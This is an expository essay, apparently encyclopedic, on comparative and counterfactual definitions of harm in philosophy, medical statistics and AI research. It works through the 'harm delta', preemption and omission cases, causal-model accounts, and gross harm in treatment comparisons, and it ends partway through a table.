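# Harm as the expected difference between acting and delaying or doing nothing

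## The definition and its parts

In ethics and decision theory, a comparative account of harm holds that an action is harmful to the extent that its expected future is worse than the expected future under some alternative. The alternative is usually doing nothing, but it may also be waiting or keeping to standard practice. Rival accounts define harm without an alternative. Some philosophers treat harm as a bad state, such as blindness or pain, and others as ending up worse off than before. The comparative account is the most widely held in philosophy. Similar accounts appear in medical statistics, where researchers judge a treatment by how patients fare with and without it, and in research on artificial intelligence, where engineers want a definition exact enough for a machine to compute.

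### Actions, outcomes and expected value

An action is anything an agent (a person, company or machine) could choose at a given moment, including doing nothing. An outcome is how the world turns out afterwards, in whatever detail matters to the choice. Each outcome has a value, a number that is higher for better outcomes. Economists and statisticians call this number utility.

Agents rarely know which outcome will follow, so they have to average. The expectation of a quantity, written E, is the average of its possible sizes, each weighted by its probability. A ticket that pays 10 on heads and nothing on tails has an expected value of 5, though no toss ever pays 5. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, give the general form for an action a in circumstances x. For a finite list of outcomes y it comes to

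E[U | a, x] = sum over all y of P(y | a, x) × U(a, x, y)

where P(y | a, x) is the probability of outcome y after that action in those circumstances, and U is the value. The circumstances are the relevant facts that the action cannot influence, such as a patient's medical history.

A counterfactual is what would have happened had the agent acted differently in the same circumstances, and the baseline is the particular alternative to which one compares the action. Northcott (2015), in *Harm and Causation*, shows why the choice of baseline matters with a stock example in which the action stays the same but the alternative changes. It seems wrong to claim that Socrates was harmed by sipping hemlock rather than guzzling it, but right to claim that he was harmed by sipping hemlock rather than wine. Scauda, Freidling and Zhao (2026), in *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions*, use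 the existing treatment policy as their baseline because, they write, "harm is inherently relative".

### The formula

For an action a and a baseline b,

harm delta = E[value if b] − E[value if a]

The harm delta is the expected value of the baseline minus the expected value of the action. A positive delta is harm, a negative delta is benefit, and zero means that the two courses are equally good in expectation. Adding the same constant to every outcome's value doesn't change the delta, because the constant cancels out. Doubling every value doubles the delta, so it is meaningful only in a stated unit, such as money or years of healthy life.

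"Harm delta" is a convenient label for an older idea, not an established term. Medical statisticians commonly do the same subtraction in the opposite order. Their conditional average treatment effect is the average outcome with a treatment minus the average outcome without it, among patients who share certain characteristics. If the value is just the health outcome, the harm delta of a treatment against no treatment is that effect with its sign reversed.

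*Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine* (Sarvet and Stensrud, 2023) defines interventionist harm, the closest relative of the harm delta that already has "harm" in its name. It occurs when a patient receives a treatment although, given the features that bear on the decision, their expected utility is lower with it than without it. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) extends the definition to cases with several treatments and uses the existing standard of care as the baseline instead of no treatment. Both definitions only classify whether harm occurs, whereas the harm delta measures the size of the difference. The word "interventionist" refers to a practical advantage that the harm delta shares. A randomised trial can estimate both averages by giving one group the treatment and another the baseline, without anyone having to know how a single patient would have fared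 under each.

### An irreversible project

Suppose a government can start an irreversible project, such as a dam that floods a valley. The project has an even chance of being worth +100 or −60. If the government waits one period, it learns which value is correct and can still decline. Value that arrives one period later counts for 0.9 as much as value today.

| Course | If the project would succeed | If it would fail | Expected value |
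|---|---|---|---|
| Start now | +100 | −60 | 20 |
| Never start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait one period, then choose | +90 | 0 | 45 |

Starting now is worth half of 100 minus half of 60, which is 20. Waiting is worth half of 90, which is 45, because the government goes ahead only if the news is good.

The harm delta of starting now is therefore 0 − 20 = −20 against doing nothing, and 45 − 20 = +25 against delay. Starting now is better than never starting but worse than waiting, because waiting keeps the chance of the gain and avoids the loss. Whether starting now is called a benefit or a harm depends on which of these two comparisons the speaker has in mind.

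Changing the baseline shifts every action's harm delta by the same amount, so it never changes how the actions rank. The baseline matters when a rule depends on where zero falls, such as a rule that forbids any action with a positive harm delta.

If a measure of harm cuts off at zero, changing the default can change which action ranks as less harmful. *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) compares an outcome with a default level of utility and counts only the shortfall. In one example, a doctor can prescribe a medication that keeps the patient stable, worth 0.5, or operate, which cures the patient (worth 1) or, with a small probability p, kills them (worth 0). If the default is full health, the medication causes harm of 0.5 and the operation an expected harm of p, so the operation is less harmful. If the patient has lived with the medication for years and 0.5 has become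 the default, the medication causes no harm and the operation an expected harm of 0.5p, so the medication is less harmful. The harm delta ranks the two options the same way under both defaults, because it counts the cures in the operation's favor whatever the default is.

### Whose value, over what time, and on whose probabilities

The formula does not specify whose value to use. Richens and colleagues use the utility of the person affected by the action, and they point out that the agent may be entirely unaware of that person's preferences. The choice matters because a harm delta calculated from the agent's own utility would show only whether the agent had chosen badly by its own standards.

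The value of an action that affects many people can be calculated by adding up its value for each person, but two doubts that Beckers and colleagues raise about adding up harms also apply here. First, the sum assumes that one unit of harm to one person equals one unit to another. Second, it ignores who bears the harm. They imagine two policies that each do one unit of harm to 1,000 people in a population of 100,000. Most of us would feel quite differently about the policies if the 1,000 all came from a single poor minority in one case and were picked by chance in the other. They propose a penalty that applies whenever the average harm to some group, named in advance, exceeds the average for everyone by more than a set margin. Adding values also requires deciding whether to count people who may never exist. A commenter in the forum thread *Mogensen and MacAskill the paralysis argument* proposes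 including them, with each person's probability of existing, which may differ between actions, already counted in the expectation.

The definition also has to specify a time horizon. Northcott observes that an economic policy that raises output this year but lowers it next year, compared with leaving policy unchanged, can be called beneficial or harmful depending on which year one cares about. Suppose such a policy adds 10 to output this year and takes away 15 next year. Its harm delta is −10 over one year. Over two years it is +5, or +3.5 if next year's output counts for 0.9 of this year's. With a discount factor of 0.6, the two-year figure is −1, so the policy is beneficial again. A harm delta is therefore incomplete without a stated horizon and discount rate, and two analysts who agree on every fact can still disagree about its sign. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund,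 Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) follows the common practice of summing over an unlimited future and giving each later step a smaller weight, so that the total stays finite.

The expected difference depends on whose probabilities are used, normally those of the agent at the moment of choice. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines the "counterfactual harm gap" of a decision relative to a default decision using an AI system's own internal model of the world, so the gap is the harm that system expects. An observer with better information may get a different answer. Someone who already knew that the dam would fail would calculate a harm delta of +60 for starting now relative to doing nothing, while the government, reasoning correctly from what it knew, would calculate −20.

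### Before and after, risk, and regret

The baseline is what would have happened without the action, not the state of things before it. Northcott discusses a case in which someone stops a surgeon from operating to cure your blindness. Your condition does not change, but they have harmed you, because you would otherwise have been able to see. A drug that slows a progressive disease leaves the patient worse off than last year but better off than they would have been without it, so its harm delta is negative. In the dam example, the two comparisons agree because nothing changes if the government does nothing. They give different results when conditions would change even without the action. Marklund and colleagues define their baseline as the value attained if nobody deploys an AI agent, in which case people may continue to improve their surroundings. An agent that kept the world exactly as it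 found it could therefore fall below that baseline.

Risk, meaning the chance of a bad outcome, doesn't measure how bad that outcome would be. Starting the dam now carries a one-half chance of failure. If the loss from failure were 150 instead of 60, the chance would still be one half, but the harm delta against doing nothing would rise from −20 to +25. Sawant and Stensrud give a medical example, using invented trial results for latent tuberculosis. They rank six outcomes from death (1) to a full cure without side effects (6) and, for simplicity, use the rank as the value. Without treatment, one patient in six dies within the year and the rest keep the latent infection, ranked 4. With strong antibiotics, nobody dies, but half the patients develop an extensively drug-resistant form, ranked 2, and the other half recover with some side effects, ranked 5. Both options have an expected value of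 3.5, so the harm delta is zero even though the risks are very different. Anyone who thinks this result gives the deaths too little weight is objecting to the values, since a scale that put death much further below the other outcomes would favour the antibiotics.

An average also doesn't show how many individuals end up worse off. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a harm rate, the proportion of individuals who do worse under one action than they would have done under another. If an action's effects vary widely from person to person, its harm rate can be high even when its average outcome is better.

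Regret is the shortfall from the best available option. For the dam, the best option is waiting, so starting now has a regret of 25. This equals its harm delta against delay because the baseline, delay, is also the best option. Never starting has the largest regret of the three courses, 45, but its harm delta against doing nothing is zero because it is doing nothing. When there are only two options, a positive harm delta always equals the regret, which may be why discussions of a single treatment seldom need to separate them. Marklund and colleagues need to separate them because much theory about machines that learn from rewards measures performance against the optimum. They object that such results don't show whether a system does some good, but less than it might have, or leaves people worse off than no system at all.

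### Expected harm and harm that has occurred

The harm delta is an expected difference, estimated before the outcome is known. Once the outcome is known, we can ask a different question: whether the action actually left someone worse off than the baseline would have. Philosophers usually discuss harm in this second sense, under the counterfactual comparative account, which holds that an act harms someone if and only if they would have been better off had it not been done.

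Richens and colleagues define harm and benefit separately. Given an outcome, the harm is how much better the person would have done under the default action, averaged over whatever remains uncertain about that alternative. Cases where they would have done no better count as zero. Benefit is defined the same way, as how much worse the person would have done under the default. Averaging each over the outcomes that might follow an action gives its expected harm and expected benefit before anyone takes it. The paper's first theorem shows that expected benefit minus expected harm equals the action's expected utility minus the default's. The harm delta is the negative of this difference, or expected harm minus expected benefit.

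The dam has an even chance of failing or succeeding. If it fails, starting now leaves people 60 worse off than doing nothing, and if it succeeds, they are 100 better off. The harm delta against doing nothing is therefore half of 60 minus half of 100, or −20. Compared with delay, failure still leaves people 60 worse off, because a government that had waited would have declined to build. Success leaves them only 10 better off, because the delayed project would have left them 90 better off. The harm delta against delay is therefore half of 60 minus half of 10, or +25. An act with a negative harm delta can still do actual harm, as this one does when the dam fails.

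An action can also have a positive harm delta and harm no one, as when a driver speeds through a village at night and meets nobody. Negligence law generally gives the villagers no claim against him. Adar and Perry (2023) argue in *Negligence Without Harm* that exposing another person to foreseeable, unreasonable risk is a moral wrong and should be grounds for a claim, even when no accident happens.

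## Counterfactual harm and the cases that test it

The counterfactual comparative account leaves out the averaging and compares two complete histories: what happened, and what would have happened otherwise. Johansson and Risberg (2022), in *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, list it as one of the two most prominent accounts of harm. Hanna (2015), in *Harm: Omission, Preemption, Freedom*, makes the comparison exact with possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could have gone. An event e harms a person S overall if and only if

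S's well-being in the closest world without e > S's well-being in the actual world

The closest world is the one most similar to ours in which e doesn't occur. Subtracting the right side from the left gives something very like a harm delta, except that it involves no probabilities and the baseline is always the closest world, not one that somebody chooses.

Not everyone reads "without e" this way. Eggleston (2025), in *Some Acts Really Harm*, discusses three readings that the philosopher Alastair Norcross considers: the agent does nothing, the agent isn't there at all, or the world is as much like ours as it can be without the act. These readings differ whenever the agent would otherwise have done something else.

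Joel Feinberg defended an influential version of the counterfactual account in 1986. He was writing about criminal law, and for legal harm he also required a violation of someone's rights, as Shiffrin (2012) points out in *Harm and Its Moral Significance*. Johansson and Risberg name Derek Parfit and David Boonin among the account's supporters. Much of the recent defence against counterexamples comes from Neil Feit and from Klocksiem (2012), in *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm*.

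Ben Bradley thinks the defence fails. In *Doing Away with Harm* (2012), he lists seven things a theory of harm should do, and Rabenberg's *Harm* (2015) goes through them one by one. The theory should fit the clear cases, apply to all sorts of beings, avoid assuming that harming is wrong, find a common core in all harms and stay neutral about what well-being is. It should also make harm matter, both in planning one's own life and in setting moral limits on what people may do. Bradley grants that the counterfactual account has many virtues, but he thinks it gets some clear cases badly wrong and that no rival has won support. He calls the notion of harm "a Frankensteinian jumble" and wants to replace it with better-behaved notions.

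### Preemption

Alice robs Bob of his golf clubs. If she hadn't, Eve would have robbed him a moment later. The objection has four steps:

1. An event harms Bob only if he would have been better off without it.
2. Without Alice's robbery, Eve would have taken the clubs, so Bob would have been no better off.
3. Alice's robbery therefore didn't harm Bob.
4. But it obviously did.

Bradley's own example does not depend on a second agent. Batman dies of a heart attack just before a flaming cannonball would have killed him, so the counterfactual account implies that the heart attack did not harm him.

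Klocksiem and Hanna reply that "harm" has two senses here. Life-saving surgery harms a patient in one respect, because it is invasive, but benefits them overall. Similarly, the heart attack harms Batman in some respect but not overall. It is hard to say in what respect. Suppose two people shoot a third at the same instant, and either shot alone would have killed painlessly. Neither shot deprives the victim of anything, since the other would have been enough. Hanna therefore borrows Feit's argument that several events can harm someone together even if none of them does so alone. Each shot, like the heart attack, then counts as harmful in some respect because it belongs to a group of events that deprives the victim of a future. Bradley admits that this has some appeal, since a Batman who knew he was about to die either way would have little reason to care what killed him.

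Norcross offers a harder case. A basketball coach in a rage chokes a philosopher, but would have dismembered him if he hadn't taken anger-management classes. In the closest world without the choking, the philosopher is much worse off, so the account implies that choking him was a benefit. Norcross generalises that the more malevolent an agent is, the more of his cruelties count as kindnesses on this account. Eggleston defends the account but finds this objection convincing, so he gives up the closest-world reading and defends the other two.

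Hanna still uses closest worlds, but he compares a free act with the closest world in which the agent performs no free act *of that type*, where the agent's intentions fix the type. The coach meant to hurt the philosopher, who would have been better off if the coach hadn't tried. But the coach also meant to restrain himself, and an act of restraint looks beneficial. To avoid a contradiction, Hanna has to rank the coach's intentions by how fundamental they are. His account also assumes that anyone who acts freely could have acted otherwise, which many philosophers deny. It gets the case right, but only by making the harm to the victim depend on the attacker's intentions.

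### Omission

Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, but the Joker persuades Batman to keep them. Robin would have been better off if Batman had given him the clubs, so the counterfactual account implies that Batman harmed Robin. Bradley objects that merely failing to benefit someone isn't harming them.

Klocksiem's answer depends on which possible world is closest to the actual one. In his example, Archie buys a hat for Jughead and then decides to keep it. Someone who changes his mind so easily probably would never have given the hat away, so Jughead loses nothing. Hanna agrees if Archie's reasons are selfish. But if Archie starts to worry that Jughead won't like the hat because a pretentious fashion critic mocks it, the closest world may be one in which Archie ignores the critic and gives Jughead the hat.

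Hanna prefers to accept that Batman's change of mind harms Robin, though only slightly. The Joker harms Robin by preventing a benefit, and he does it only by changing Batman's mind. Batman's change of mind has exactly the same effect on Robin, so if the Joker's act harms him, the change of mind does too. Preventing a benefit can certainly be a harm, as when someone steals medicine on its way to a dying patient. Hanna adds that the account doesn't imply that we harm people whenever we fail to benefit them. If Batman considers giving Robin the Batmobile as well and decides against it, the closest world without that decision may be one in which he never thought of it. Robin wouldn't get the Batmobile in that world either, so the decision wouldn't harm him.

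This reply is consistent, but if withholding a present can be a harm, it is hard to explain why preventing and relieving harm would matter more morally than providing benefits of similar size, as Shiffrin holds. Hanna answers that a theory of harm only has to identify harms, and that other parts of moral theory can determine how much each one matters. Carlson doesn't think these two tasks can be separated so easily. He argues that the counterfactual account is incompatible with harm having any relevance to prudence or morality, and that neither appeals to context nor explicit contrasts solve this problem.

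### Preventing worse

Veronica pulls Betty out of a fast river and accidentally breaks her arm. Betty would otherwise have drowned, so the rescue left her better off and, on the counterfactual account, did not harm her. Shiffrin, who devised the case, thinks the rescue did harm her. She argues similarly that when an amputation saves a patient's life, the loss of the leg still calls for pain relief and a prosthesis, and whoever inflicts that loss needs the kind of justification that harm requires.

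The distinction between harm overall and harm in some respect is useful here. Betty needs treatment because the broken arm is a harm in one respect, but Veronica was right to grab her because the rescue is a benefit overall. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether "harm" without qualification should mean harm overall or harm in some respect.

### Non-identity

The non-identity problem concerns acts that determine who will exist. Suppose a woman who conceives now will have a child with a serious illness, whose life will still be worth living. If she waits a few months, she will have a different, healthy child. The sick child would then never exist, and it seems that never existing can't be better for someone than a life worth living. On the counterfactual account, then, conceiving now doesn't harm the child. Many people still feel that it is wrong for the mother to conceive now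 because the child will be ill.

One response is to allow comparisons with non-existence. Bradley (2012), in *Asymmetries in Benefiting, Harming and Creating*, argues that bringing someone into existence can harm or benefit them. Death raises a similar question. Matthew Hanser objects that comparative accounts can't explain why death is bad for the person who dies, because the dead have no level of well-being. Northcott replies that death can have a value of zero, and that people already talk this way when they say someone would be "better off dead". If never existing also counts as zero, creating a life of unrelieved misery is a harm. But the sick child's life in the original case is above zero, so creating that life still doesn't count as a harm.

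Defenders of the account can accept that result and explain in another way what is wrong with the mother's choice. Others change the account of harm. Gardner (2014) rejects the best-known alternative, the non-comparative account, but argues that other appeals to harm may still solve the non-identity problem.

### The rivals and their costs

The temporal account takes the person's earlier condition as its baseline, so it misses the harm done to the blind patient when someone stops the surgeon from operating. A defender could reply that the patient was better off earlier, when a cure was on its way. Shiffrin answers that the patient was better off then only because of what was about to happen, so this reply turns the temporal account into the counterfactual one.

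Zhou (2024), in *What it means for an event to harm*, keeps the historical baseline but adds causation. An event harms a person if and only if it *causes* them to be worse off than before. This resolves two of the hard cases. The heart attack caused Batman to go from alive to dead, whatever the cannonball would have done, and Robin is no worse off without golf clubs than he was that morning. The blind patient is still a problem, because stopping the surgeon did not make the patient worse off than before. Zhou also takes no position on what causation is and relies on common-sense judgments about it, so the definition is only as exact as those judgments.

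Non-comparative accounts define harm without a baseline. For Shiffrin, harm is a condition that clashes severely with a person's will or cuts them off from it. Elizabeth Harman counts as harms states that are worse than a healthy bodily state, such as pain, disease, deformity and early death. Either view can say that the sick child suffers harm, regardless of who else might have existed. Rabenberg gives counterexamples. Mice probably have no wills, but people can certainly harm them. A genius whom a brain injury leaves with average intelligence isn't in a bad state, and neither is a billionaire who loses a thousand dollars, yet Rabenberg thinks both have suffered harm. Shiffrin disagrees about the billionaire. Harman's view can also count an improvement as harm if the new state is still bad. In Rabenberg's example, you have lost an arm and a clumsy magician gives you a new one that hurts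 when you raise it. On Harman's view he has harmed you, because he caused a new and bad state.

On Northcott's contrastive account, an event c harms a person if c *rather than* some alternative c\* causes an outcome e *rather than* e\*, and e leaves the person worse off than e\* would have. Someone who lives happily in one country might have been happier in another, and whether living in the first harms them depends on whether the second is a relevant contrast. The question has an answer, and an objective one, only once the contrasts are specified. Norcross holds a similar view, on which the conversational context determines the alternative. Eggleston objects that this would let a speaker say, correctly, "Yesterday I truly called that act a harming, but it was not a harming." Bradley objects that a contrastive account can't explain why harm should matter morally. *The Question-Centered Account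 of Harm and Benefit*, forthcoming in *Noûs*, also restricts the comparison to relevant alternatives, but derives them from the practical questions that a situation raises for the person affected.

A harm delta already carries its contrast with it, so Eggleston's odd sentence can't arise.

### A definition built on causal models

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, think that many of these puzzles are about causation, for which computer scientists already have tools. A causal model is a list of variables with equations for how each depends on the others. The simplest test of causation is whether the outcome would have differed but for the event. That test fails in cases of preemption, so the definition they use also lets us hold some other variables at their actual values while changing the event.

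They add a utility for each outcome, from 0 to 1, and a default utility, which is the level that the person could reasonably expect. An event harms someone if it meets two conditions, and it *strictly* harms them if it also meets a third:

- **H1.** The actual outcome's utility is below the default.
- **H2.** The event, rather than some alternative, causes the actual outcome rather than a better one.
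- **H3.** The outcome that would really have followed from that alternative is at least as good as the actual one.

In their main example, a self-driving car finds a stationary car ahead and has no time to alert its driver, Bob, so it steers into the safety fence and injures him. If it had done nothing, the collision would have injured him much more severely. We can assign a utility of 0.5 to the fence injury, 0 to the collision and 1 to no injury, and set the default utility to 1.

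| Scenario | Bob's utility | Its role |
|---|---|---|
| The car steers into the fence | 0.5 | What happened; below the default, so H1 holds |
| No steering, with "no collision" held fixed | 1 | Better than what happened, so H2 holds |
| No steering, and events take their course | 0 | Worse than what happened, so H3 fails |

The car harmed Bob but didn't strictly harm him, and the manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified. Bob disagrees, saying that if the car had alerted him, he would have swerved around the obstacle unhurt. If we add that option to the model and assume he is right about his driving, there is an alternative whose real outcome is 1, so H3 holds and the car strictly harmed him. The dispute is then about which options the car had, and the definition doesn't settle that.

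The same method handles the heart attack case. If we hold fixed that the cannonball didn't kill Batman and remove the heart attack, he lives. In the golf clubs case, the verdict depends on the default. If Robin had no reason to expect the clubs, his utility isn't below the default and H1 fails. If he has been Batman's caddy for years and gets a new set every season, H1 holds. Likewise, a customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States but not in a European country where nobody expects one. Beckers and colleagues offer no general recipe for choosing the default and regard this flexibility as a merit.

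### Default actions and causal paths

Richens and colleagues, who measure harm and benefit separately, also use causal models, but their default is an action rather than a level of utility. They think "Did Alice harm Bob?" is incomplete, just as "Was the treatment effective?" is incomplete without a comparison to another treatment or none. To complete the question about Alice, one has to specify a default action and, where it matters, which causal paths count.

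If Alice has no duty to give Bob her golf clubs, the default is that she keeps them, so keeping them does zero harm. If she is a shop clerk and Bob has already paid, the default is that she hands them over, so keeping them does harm equal to their full value. In the case of the two robbers, we ignore the effect of Alice's act on Eve's. We assume Eve would still have stayed away, as she actually did. Bob would then have kept his clubs if Alice hadn't robbed him, so Alice harmed him directly.

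Richens and colleagues' best argument for specifying which causal paths count is a pair of cases with identical causal structure. In one, a thief takes $1 from Bob, which stops a better thief from taking $2. In the other, someone shoots a captive to spare him death by torture. Most people say that the thief harmed Bob and that the shooter didn't harm the captive. No formula based only on causal structure and utilities can give both verdicts. Richens and colleagues count only the direct path for the thief but every path for the shooter, because the shooter fired only to prevent the torture.

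They also give a counterexample to the rival definition, in which an officer counts as harming a soldier he could not have saved. The soldier is drowning, and the officer decides not to swim out. One enemy sniper will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and a second will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The second sniper fires and the soldier dies. If we hold fixed that the first sniper didn't fire, a rescue would have saved the soldier, so the officer's decision counts as a cause of his death and therefore as a harm. It even counts as strict harm, because a rescue attempt would in fact have been equally fatal and H3 requires only that the alternative be no worse.

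Beckers and colleagues object that Richens and colleagues' theory gives the wrong verdict when a doctor prescribes the standard drug and the patient has a rare and terrible reaction. If the standard drug is the default action, the theory implies that it can't have harmed the patient. Richens and colleagues answer that the default is only a point of comparison and that here one should compare the drug with no treatment. Beckers and colleagues reply that the theory then needs an account of which defaults are legitimate, and it has none. The freedom to choose paths makes this problem worse, because a modeller can adjust them to get the desired verdict. Beckers and colleagues also suspect their opponents of confusing harm with blame. Suppose that Eve will rob Robin unless he is holding a golf club, and Batman, who doesn't know this, keeps his clubs instead of giving them to Robin. Beckers and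 colleagues accept that Batman harmed Robin, since a forest fire can also harm people without being to blame.

Both theories let the user choose a setting without giving a rule for choosing it. Richens and colleagues are right that specifying the comparison resolves much of the disagreement, but the thief and shooter cases show how much judgment this requires. Someone has to decide to include the torture in the comparison and leave out the second theft, and the reasons for that decision seem moral.

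### The same cases before anyone acts

A definition based on expected outcomes can avoid much of this, because it measures how the future depends on a choice, not which past event deserves the credit or blame. In the officer's case, we can calculate the harm delta of staying on the bank, compared with swimming out, without deciding who caused the death. It is 0.8 lives if he knows nothing of the snipers and thinks a rescue has an 80% chance of success, and zero if he knows about both snipers.

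The coach case is also no longer a puzzle, provided the baseline doesn't depend on his temper. Choking the philosopher has a large positive delta compared with walking away. His violence would count in his favor only if the baseline were whatever he would otherwise have done.

Preemption remains a problem for this measure. Suppose the clubs are worth 1 to Bob and that, if Alice leaves him alone, Eve will rob him with probability p. The harm delta for Bob of Alice robbing him, compared with leaving him alone, is 1 − p. This is 0.1 at p = 0.9 and zero if Eve is certain to rob him. The delta correctly measures how much Alice's choice matters to Bob, but a rule that forbade only acts with a positive delta would let Alice rob him when it is zero. The rule would also let Eve rob him if she were certain that Alice otherwise would. Each robbery would then have a delta of zero, although a joint decision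 to rob Bob, compared with both women leaving him alone, would have a delta of 1. The deltas of separate acts therefore needn't add up to the delta of doing them together.

In the non-identity case, the amount of harm depends on whether the calculation tracks particular people or adds up the well-being of whoever exists. Suppose the sick child conceived now would have a life worth 60, the healthy child conceived later would have a life worth 80, and everyone else is unaffected. Conceiving now then has a total harm delta of 20 compared with waiting, although it makes no one who ever lives worse off. Someone who thinks only losses to particular people count will reject the 20, and the formula can't resolve the disagreement because it doesn't specify whose value to include.

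## Net expected loss and harm not offset by benefit

The harm delta is a difference between two averages, so gains in some cases cancel losses in others. Suppose one treatment saves four patients in ten and kills one in ten who would otherwise have lived, while another saves three in ten and kills nobody. Their harm deltas are equal. Anyone who thinks the one death in ten matters in its own right needs a second measure that counts only the losses.

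### Comparing case by case

The separate expected harm and expected benefit that Richens and colleagues define are measures of this kind. They can go by the names gross harm and gross benefit, because neither offsets the other. Let U_a be the value that a person would get under action a, and U_b the value that the same person would get under the baseline b in the same circumstances. Then

gross harm = E[max(0, U_b − U_a)]

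gross benefit = E[max(0, U_a − U_b)]

Here max(0, x) is x if x is positive and zero otherwise. The maximum is inside the expectation because averaging first would give max(0, E[U_b] − E[U_a]), which is the harm delta cut off at zero. Any action that did better than the baseline on average would then count as harmless.

The proof of Richens and colleagues' first theorem takes two lines. For any number x, max(0, x) − max(0, −x) = x. Put U_a − U_b in place of x, average both sides, and the result is

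E[U_a] − E[U_b] = gross benefit − gross harm

Gross harm therefore equals the harm delta plus gross benefit. It is never smaller than the harm delta, and the two are equal only if the action has no chance of making anyone better off. If one action has 10 more gross harm and 10 more gross benefit than another, their harm deltas are the same, so someone who cares only about expected value will be indifferent between them.

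The theorem requires harm and benefit to be measured from the same baseline, but Beckers and colleagues would sometimes use a different baseline for each. In their example, a child's family expects each birthday guest to bring a gift worth between $15 and $20. A gift worth less than $15 harms the child, one worth more than $20 benefits the child, and one within the range does neither. Replacing a $15 gift with a $20 one then makes the child better off without changing the harm or the benefit, so benefit minus harm no longer equals the change in value.

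Gross harm is also different from risk. Richens and colleagues imagine that Alice has invested $80 and that her return follows a bell curve with a mean of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant could cancel the investment and return the $80. Compared with leaving the investment alone, cancelling has a harm delta of $20. This is a gross harm of about $51, from the cases in which she would have earned more than $80, minus a gross benefit of about $31, from the cases in which she would have earned less. The assistant could instead make a trade that adds $10 to whatever the investment returns. This trade has zero gross harm even though it leaves Alice's uncertainty unchanged, while cancelling has a large gross harm and removes all the uncertainty.

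Even gross harm lets gains cancel losses within a single case, because it compares how well off the person is overall. Betty's broken arm adds nothing to the gross harm of pulling her out of the river if she would otherwise have drowned. The same problem arises in an example from Richens and colleagues. Alice hacks Bob's credit card and takes some money, and his colleague Eve feels sorry for him and gives him the same amount. Bob ends up no poorer, so the total harm of the theft is zero. To count the theft as a harm, Richens and colleagues hold Eve's gift fixed and measure only the direct effect of Alice's theft, as they did with the two robbers.

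### Two treatments with the same survival rate

Richens and colleagues' main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction, so the survival rate is the same.

To find out who gains and who loses, we need to know how the same patient would do under each option. Richens and colleagues assume three independent traits. Half of all patients are robust enough to recover without treatment, 40% are resistant to treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to treatment 2. Multiplying these shares gives four possible fates:

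| Compared with no treatment, the patient | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| survives either way | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| survives only if treated | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| survives only if untreated | 0 | 0.1 |
| dies either way | 0.2 | 0.1 |

If survival is worth 1 and death 0, the second row gives the gross benefit and the third gives the gross harm. Treatment 1 has a gross benefit of 0.3 and a gross harm of 0. Treatment 2 has a gross benefit of 0.4 and a gross harm of 0.1. The harm delta is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3 for both treatments.

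According to Richens and colleagues, doctors systematically favour treatment 1. They cite no study of doctors, but the preference is easy to understand. Everyone who dies under treatment 1 would have died anyway, whereas half of those who die under treatment 2 would be alive if the doctor had done nothing.

The figure of 0.1 depends on the assumption that the allergy is independent of robustness. If only patients who would have died anyway were allergic, treatment 2 would have a gross harm of 0 and a gross benefit of 0.3. If only patients who would have recovered were allergic, the gross harm would be 0.2 and the gross benefit 0.5. Survival would be 80% in all three cases, so comparing survival rates in a trial is not enough to measure gross harm.

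Beckers and colleagues agree that treatment 1 is less harmful, but they get 0.16 for treatment 1 and 0.2 for treatment 2. For each alternative that would have led to a better outcome, they calculate

max(0, min(default utility, utility under the alternative) − actual utility)

and take the largest result, provided that the choice of this action over that alternative caused the actual outcome. The minimum keeps anyone from being blamed for failing to do the impossible or the exceptional. If the customary tip on a $100 bill is $20 but the customer has only $5, a tip of $1 does $4 of harm, not $19. If the customer has $30, a tip of $20 does no harm.

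For the two treatments, Beckers and colleagues set the default at being cured and consider all three options at once. Treatment 1 leaves 20% of patients dead, and treatment 2 would have saved four-fifths of them, so treatment 1 has a harm of 0.16. Treatment 2 kills 20% of patients and has a harm of 0.2. Beckers and colleagues count all of these deaths as harms, even those of patients the disease would otherwise have killed, because the treatment actually caused them. Giving no treatment has a harm of 0.46, since half of all patients die and at least one of the treatments would have saved 92% of those.

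| Option | Survival | Harm delta against no treatment | Gross harm against no treatment | Harm on Beckers and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.46 |
| Treatment 1 | 80% | −0.3 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | −0.3 | 0.1 | 0.20 |

Richens and colleagues reply that medicine normally measures a drug's harms against a placebo, and that a drug that helps some patients less than another would is less effective for them, not harmful. This seems right as a description of medical usage. But Beckers and colleagues have a good objection to using gross harm alone. If treatment 2 were the only one available, a doctor minimising gross harm compared with no treatment would treat nobody, and half the patients would die, compared with a fifth if they were treated. Every baseline has zero gross harm compared with itself, so minimising gross harm alone can never justify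 departing from the baseline. Richens and colleagues avoid this by weighing harm against expected utility.

### The objection from comparing treatments in pairs

Sawant and Stensrud argue against basing medical decisions on counterfactual harm at all. They prefer interventionist harm, which exists whenever the harm delta against standard care is positive. They add a third option to the tuberculosis example, weak antibiotics, which cure one patient in six without side effects (ranked 6) and leave the rest with a multidrug-resistant form of the disease (ranked 3). If the ranks are used as values, weak antibiotics are worth 3.5 on average, the same as strong antibiotics or no treatment.

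The trials don't show how the same patient would do under all three options. In one version that Sawant and Stensrud consider, patients who do better than average under one option also tend to do better under the others:

| Share of patients | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 1/3 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 1/3 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 1/6 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

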